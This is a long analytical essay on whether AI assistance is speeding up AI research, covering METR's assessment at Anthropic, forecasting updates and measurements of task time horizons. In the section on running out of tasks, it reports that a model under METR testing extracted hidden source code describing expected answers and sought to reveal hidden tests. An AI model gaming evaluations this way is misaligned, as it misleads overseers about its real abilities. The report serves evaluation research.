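Nobody has measured r for AI doing AI research, because people still do much of the work. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. A value at the low end would mean that progress slows markedly, and one at the high end would mean that it speeds up explosively.

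The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means r, that implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but with each step needing more resources than the last.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as research effort. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that software efficiency triples every year while a company's research staff grows 1.5-fold and its computing power for experiments grows fourfold. Then r is 2.7 (log 3/log 1.5) if only staff count, 0.8 (log 3/log 4) if only computing power counts, and 1.2 if both count equally. The same data can therefore put r on either side of the threshold.

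Research done by AI still depends on experiments. AI adds labour, but if hardware is fixed, the computing power available for testing ideas doesn't grow. If labour and experiments count equally and only labour grows, an r of 1.2 has the effect of an r of 0.6, and the feedback loop slows down. This is the main argument that limited computing power will prevent runaway progress.

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, which would restore the full 1.2. But if the most informative experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, developers may use the saved compute to make each one more ambitious and still have enough for only a few.

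*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power as a possible bottleneck, citing a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, among others. Whitfill and Wu fitted two statistical models to data from four AI companies. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in the first model, but not in the second, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models. The historical record is not enough to show which is right.

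### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence on whether the feedback loop has started to change the rate of progress. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

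METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, but the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
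| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the scores were too low just before October 2025, the climb since then would look steeper than it was.

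METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster progress began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

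Outsiders can debate the estimate of 1.9, but they can't check most of the reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. It also reported that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

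METR had no financial reason to exaggerate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its staff also seem to have changed their minds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A result that surprises the people who produce it is less likely to reflect what they wanted to find, but it could still be wrong if the evidence they saw was unrepresentative.

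The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's safety policy sets it at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI plausibly caused the change. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

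### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity:

1. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
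2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and computing power grows as before, research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 then needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, the labour speed-up might need to be about tenfold.

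Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings, in each hour. Anthropic's staff had reported something like a fourfold speed-up, but the post called even that very unlikely.

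Anthropic staff now report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, and Cotra finds it striking that this matches her estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and how the questions were asked, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

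The second step in the calculation is the weakest. Economists often use a formula in which scarce computing power limits what extra labour can do. With a moderate bottleneck (an exponent of −0.5 and equal weights), speeding up research threefold takes about 42 times the labour, and no amount of labour could speed it up more than fourfold. Someone who finds these numbers implausible can reverse Cotra's argument and conclude that either computing power is less of a bottleneck than the formula implies, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

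Naam and Cotra agree that ideas get harder to find. Naam concludes that the loop will weaken, while Cotra concludes that if progress really has stayed at twice the old pace, AI must already be contributing a great deal. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, that we are not seeing signs of acceleration. METR's data count against that claim, but they don't refute his estimate of the loop's strength. By the formula for a pile with an outside source, feedback that doubled the pace would correspond to k = 0.5, half the value needed for it to sustain itself. Nobody has shown that research follows this formula, but it illustrates why a doubling alone doesn't prove that the loop is a runaway one.

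### How much one estimate moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

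They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Several methods gave them similar dates:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July to September 2027 |
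| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods use Anthropic's recent data or METR's interpretation of them, so one error could move several dates together. The full model failed, and Lifland and colleagues repaired it by discarding the runs that did not match the new estimate. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the expected date moved later. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

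Still, the first row does not depend on a feedback loop. If the current pace continued, the forecast would fall in 2027. So the case for urgency holds even if r is below 1, but it depends on whether AI systems that score higher on well-specified tasks also gain the judgement that independent research requires.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI assistance had doubled progress at Anthropic, we would expect some effect at its closest competitors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, of the research tasks given to the company's agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

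Doubling the success rate makes research less than twice as fast. If these tasks made up all of a researcher's work, and a successful agent saved all the time a task takes, researchers would get through 1.85 times (1/0.54) as much work as without AI, up from 1.3 times (1/0.77) in March. By Cotra's square-root rule, research would then go 1.36 times as fast. If half of overall progress came from training compute, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Agents would have to do 90% of the work for researchers to get through ten times as much.

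These figures are only a rough guide. Checking the agents' work takes time, which would lower them, but agents can also attempt tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, which would raise them. The figures may also be different for long tasks, which a later section covers.

In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had grown by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusions, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. We would expect experiments to level off if computing power is the bottleneck. But if AI helps researchers choose better experiments, they could learn more from each one even if the number stays flat.

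Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

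The three companies may be at different stages or measure different things. Google's steady index is the most useful evidence against a general acceleration because it measures results rather than effort. It would be stronger evidence if Google had let outsiders examine the data, as Anthropic partly did.

### The earlier break at OpenAI

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI tested for an acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures and scoring their predictions for later months. On three of the measures, a pair of separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The change in 2024 combined a one-off jump with a trend break, as the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Neither required progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

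Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not establish an exact growth rate. The three measures also lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of work. The same is true of METR's result, which is limited to "well-specified tasks".

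nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's acceleration is a late repeat of OpenAI's, points to how the lead changed hands. OpenAI pulled ahead after its break in 2024, so the trend for the best models in the industry became almost the same as OpenAI's own trend. Anthropic caught up and took over the lead only after its own break. The industry as a whole therefore did not speed up twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before. Each company doubled its pace once, and nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because in 2024 they weren't good enough.

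This is a serious alternative because it explains two breaks with one cause, large-scale reinforcement learning. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But some evidence does not fit. Anthropic gained about ten index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same pretraining loss, months before its trend broke. Training after pretraining was therefore helping well before late 2025, though perhaps on a smaller scale. Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since April 2026, which reinforcement learning cannot have caused directly because it comes after pretraining.

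The two explanations differ more clearly about the future. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the length of tasks that models can complete, predicts that the faster trend will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Suppose, for example, that total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% to 50% in successive years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold in the first year and 20-fold in the second. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than fourfold a year. The rising share eventually stops adding to growth, whereas the effect of AI assistance would get stronger as the assistants improved.

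### A jump, a trend break or compounding acceleration

The data from Anthropic are also consistent with a jump. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, belonged to a new, larger class of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that above-trend computing power produced Mythos's lead, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but that explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

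*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double speed. If so, a single straight line after October 2025 would not show that the pace was still rising.

dprkay also lists other possible causes. Of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted, two named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, apart from the fact that it did not involve AI. And the index may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

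A year of data may not be enough to distinguish the three patterns. Suppose an index had been rising by 8 points every six months before something changed.

| Points gained | Jump | Trend break | Compounding acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Second half-year | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Third half-year | 8 | 16 | 29 |
| Fourth half-year | 8 | 16 | 43 |

All three gain 32 points in the first year, so someone who compares only annual totals will see the same doubling. In the second year, they gain 16, 32 and 72 points.

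Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the rate fell back towards 15, the past year would look like a jump or a temporary burst. If it stayed at 29, that would suggest a trend break, and if it kept climbing, that would suggest compounding. The first results since METR's visit are slightly above the trend line. The scores that 机器之心 lists for Anthropic's unreleased models rose by 10.5 points between August and November 2026, or about 42 points a year. But an error of three points in one score would change that rate by 12 points a year, and the models may differ in size.

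Even a clear pattern would not show the cause. If AI did all the research and r were exactly 1, software efficiency would grow at a constant rate, and an index that tracked its logarithm would rise in a straight line. But rising investment could make the index curve upwards without any feedback. Companies would therefore need to publish how much computing power they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, and when each model finished training. If progress stayed fast after reinforcement learning's share stopped rising, nostalgebraist's explanation would look much weaker.

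An experiment could test the effect of AI more directly. Chan and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, and records of staff numbers, researchers' time and computing use. A company could give several teams similar research problems and equal budgets for experiments, with half the teams using the newest model and the rest using a year-old one. If both groups improved their algorithms equally fast, better AI assistants could hardly be causing the acceleration.

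To learn about r, the company would repeat this with each new model while varying the budget for experiments. If better assistants kept producing larger gains on a fixed budget, and each gain in software efficiency led to the next one sooner, the loop would be getting stronger without new hardware. If the gains appeared only when teams also received more chips, the rate of progress would depend on computing power. Companies may not want to publish such results, but Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive figures with auditors or report them confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals.

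## Long tasks: how small gains in reliability add up

An AI agent that took over a research project would have to get through weeks of work without going badly wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that a model producing text token by token can't do this. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, and nothing can correct it afterwards, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix the problem.

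*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls exponential decay of this kind a prominent view of language models. The formula is the same as for the five-digit sums, with steps in place of digits, but here it seems to rule out long tasks.

### Turning the formula round

The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure spoils the whole task, that length is

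n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If each step succeeds or fails independently, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps without error at 90% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. When errors are rare, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but the system can then complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

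The argument for a barrier therefore supports rapid growth instead. If developers halve the error rate per step every four months, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every four months, without any change in kind. A model attempting a task of 1,000 steps will almost certainly fail if it is 99% reliable per step, but will succeed 37% of the time at 99.9% and 90% of the time at 99.99%. In Adler's terms, the difference between a model that can do the task and one that can't is superficial, and the underlying quantity is the error rate.

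LeCun's conclusion also requires that the error rate can't fall below some floor. With a floor of 0.1% per step, no model would get past 693 steps in half its attempts. Such a floor might exist, but the formula gives no reason to believe it does.

By the same formula, tasks must be much shorter if the user needs near-certainty. At 99.9% reliability per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but a 99% chance only if the task is about 10 steps long. A programmer who can check the result and try again may therefore be able to use models for long tasks years before a hospital can.

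### Errors that models catch and errors that spread

Real agents can correct their mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its feasible length rises from 69 steps to 693 even though its first attempts are no better. This works well in programming, where a failed test reveals the mistake, but a wrong assumption in a business plan may give no such signal.

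Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, to test only how well they carried out the plan. The models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. Larger models kept going for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when the preceding text contained their own earlier errors. Letting the models reason before each answer largely fixed this problem, but making them larger did not.

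METR gave a similar diagnosis when it introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It said agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

Accumulated slips can't fully explain failures on long tasks, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, with six runs per task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two-thirds.

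*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from something in the task that the model can't do, however often it tries. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such an obstacle, so success still falls with length. But to complete longer tasks, models have to gain skills as well as make fewer slips.

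### How METR measures the length of a task

METR does not count steps. It measures a task by how long a skilled person takes:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it relies on an expert's figure instead.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and a program checks each result.
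3. METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log T, where p is the chance of success and T is the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of T at which p is one half.

METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long people take, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people whose times METR uses have little context for each task, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff.

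The logistic curve falls more slowly than LeCun's formula. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of human time, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete a ten-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, it would succeed in about one attempt in four.

The horizon is a poor way to tell the two curves apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They differ most on tasks far shorter or longer than the horizon, where they predict very different success rates.

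### From two seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
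| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR first estimated, in 2025, that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or tenfold growth a year. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's latest update, from November 2026. These estimates don't yet show the slowdown that the forum post expected in 2026 or 2027, although an average over several years could hide a recent change.

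The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

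A model's horizon on METR's chart can jump while its ability rises steadily, because equal steps on the chart are not always equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold step, to five hours, needs a much larger one. Between GPT-4 and o1, models moved through nearly all of this 2-to-30-minute range. Most of the effect is not visible in METR's published figures, because they assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. After rescaling, the figures almost match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, so the exponential trend does not depend on this plateau in difficulty.

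Ge and colleagues (2026) questioned whether growth was exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. On the simplest sigmoid, that point comes at half of the final level. GPT-5.2, the leader until February 2026, had a horizon of about six hours, so a curve already past its midpoint would have levelled off below 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly that level in the same month, and a working week is more than three times as long. METR cautions against trusting such ceilings because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different limits. A later ceiling remains possible, but this method can't locate one before growth starts to slow.

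### Running out of tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The hardest tasks in the suite METR used until the autumn of 2026 take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks that take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

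The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR lengthened the task suite in January, and soon afterwards its *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

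Longer tasks are expensive to build. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR typically uses about four attempts per task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks to take part.

Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and looked for ways to reveal the hidden tests in others. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts (METR, 2026). A stronger model may find more loopholes, so its measured horizon could grow for reasons that have little to do with its ability to do the work.

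Cotra raises the deeper problem that very long tasks may not exist in the sense METR needs. Several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks. She compares them to a 100-question school exam, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a large project and hand out the pieces to others, and the horizon would stop being a limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

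METR responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks lack the automatic check that helps an agent notice its mistakes.

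### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He compares time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, he finds that the horizons inferred from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google.

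Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of 1 September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

This is a strong reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. Work inside a company depends on context that nobody has written down, and it often has no automatic test. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But Naam's large ratios have other causes too. His METR figures are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR has not tested most of the recent models directly.

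Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam lists and answers. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its 80% horizon to a third or a quarter if success falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's data. If two in ten are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length. A comparison at 50% would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a couple of hours, much longer than 12 minutes but much shorter than a working week.

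### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues at MIT asked whether AI masters tasks of one length after another or improves on all lengths together. They call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a small improvement takes a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks within a narrow range of lengths. In a rising tide, success depends little on length, so every improvement raises the success rate on short and long tasks alike.

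The researchers collected more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations and wrote up to two realistic examples of each. Most of the tasks take a person between one and ten hours. Five language models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager would accept the answer without changes. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of answers were good enough to use unchanged, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

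The researchers then fitted the same kind of logistic curve as METR:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T.

A tenfold increase in T lowers the left-hand side by 0.27, which takes success from 60% to about 53%. METR's slope of −1.08 would take it from 60% to 34%. If errors were independent and accumulated evenly with human time, success would drop to 0.6^10, or 0.6%. The MIT data therefore contradict LeCun's formula even more clearly than METR's do, provided that tasks that take people longer also require more steps from the model.

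Newer models raised the curve by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same period on short tasks, but their advantage shrank as tasks became longer. The researchers suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine subtasks. If so, adding parameters alone would improve performance on long tasks only slowly, which is part of what sceptics about scaling expect.

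Mertens and colleagues calculate that feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's estimates, but they warn that a flat curve of success against task length exaggerates the pace. At their slope of −0.27, a small rise in the success rate doubles the task length at which a model succeeds 60% of the time. At METR's slope, the same rate of improvement would double that length in about 11 months. Doubling times from the two studies are therefore not comparable, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in the success rate.

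### Why the two slopes differ

The MIT group tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, on which models almost never fail, but removing the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Curves for single models were mostly no steeper than the combined one. The researchers think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks have definite right answers and the MIT group's often don't.

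Subject matter alone can't explain it, since the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT data was −0.29, close to the average. The format of the tasks is a more likely explanation. Every task had to fit into a single prompt with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They could not open files, run programs or ask questions. A report that takes a person two weeks, mostly to gather the facts, may then be no more work for the model than a one-hour memo. The researchers say that the word limit rarely mattered, as 84% of answers were under 600 words. But the answers might also have been short because the long tasks, in this form, did not require much work.

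OpenAI's internal data offer a rough check because they come from real work in which agents could use tools. If the 12-minute figure for 80% success and the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours both describe October 2026, the slope between them is about −1.3. This is much closer to METR's slope than to MIT's, which suggests that success falls with length because the work involves multiple steps with tools. Two data points from one company can't establish that, and research tasks are not typical work.

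The "thousands of labour market tasks" in the MIT result also cover only part of the economy. The group used GPT-4 to screen the catalogue and kept only tasks on which a language model was expected to save at least 10% of the time. This excluded purely physical work and tasks that depend on repeated exchanges with other people. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the forecast that models will complete most of these tasks with 88–97% success by 2030 assumes that progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

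### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests the kind of work that the MIT study left out. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. People judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

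The odds of success (successes divided by failures) make it possible to compare the pace of improvement across these studies.

| Tasks | Growth in the odds of success per year | Time to go from 20% to 80% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| MIT office tasks, 2024–2025 | 1.4-fold | nearly 8 years |
| METR software tasks, at a slope of −1.08 and a doubling time of 3.6 months | 3-fold | 2.6 years |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours, March–October 2026 | 6-fold | 1.5 years |
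| Remote Labor Index, October 2025–November 2026 | about 25-fold | 10 months |

At the MIT pace, the best score on the Remote Labor Index would have risen from 2.5% to less than 4%. Freelancers in these fields have seen something much closer to a crashing wave. The comparison is not quite fair, because the MIT data end before 2026, when progress may have been faster. Agents may also have become able to handle drawings, video and other files, which would make success possible at once on many projects they had been certain to fail. The index also counts only complete successes, so the 2.5% did not reflect improvements in work that was still not good enough.

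A high score on such a test does not mean a model can replace an employee. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capabilities index.

### The same tasks, successive models

A single percentage for projects of all lengths can't show whether agents mastered the short ones first. To decide between waves and tides, researchers would have to measure the slope of success against length for each of several successive models, using the same set of tasks. A model that completes 70% of one-hour tasks should complete 58% of 100-hour tasks at MIT's slope, but only 21% at METR's.

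The tasks would need to range from minutes to weeks of measured human time, and each model would have to attempt every task several times. Evaluators could give each task in two forms, once as a self-contained prompt with a short written answer and once with the same files, tools and gaps in information as the real job. Experienced workers would grade both forms, alongside automatic tests where those exist. If the curve were flat in the first form and steep in the second, the format would explain the disagreement between MIT and METR.

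Changes in the slope from one model to the next would then bear on LeCun's argument. If the curve stayed steep and kept moving towards longer tasks at a regular pace, forecasters could predict roughly when agents would be able to do each kind of job, even though the people doing that job would see a sudden change. If the curve became flatter, agents would be getting better at catching their mistakes or dividing up the work. If success kept rising on short tasks but stalled on long ones through several generations of models, that would be the first good evidence of a limit on how low the error rate can go.

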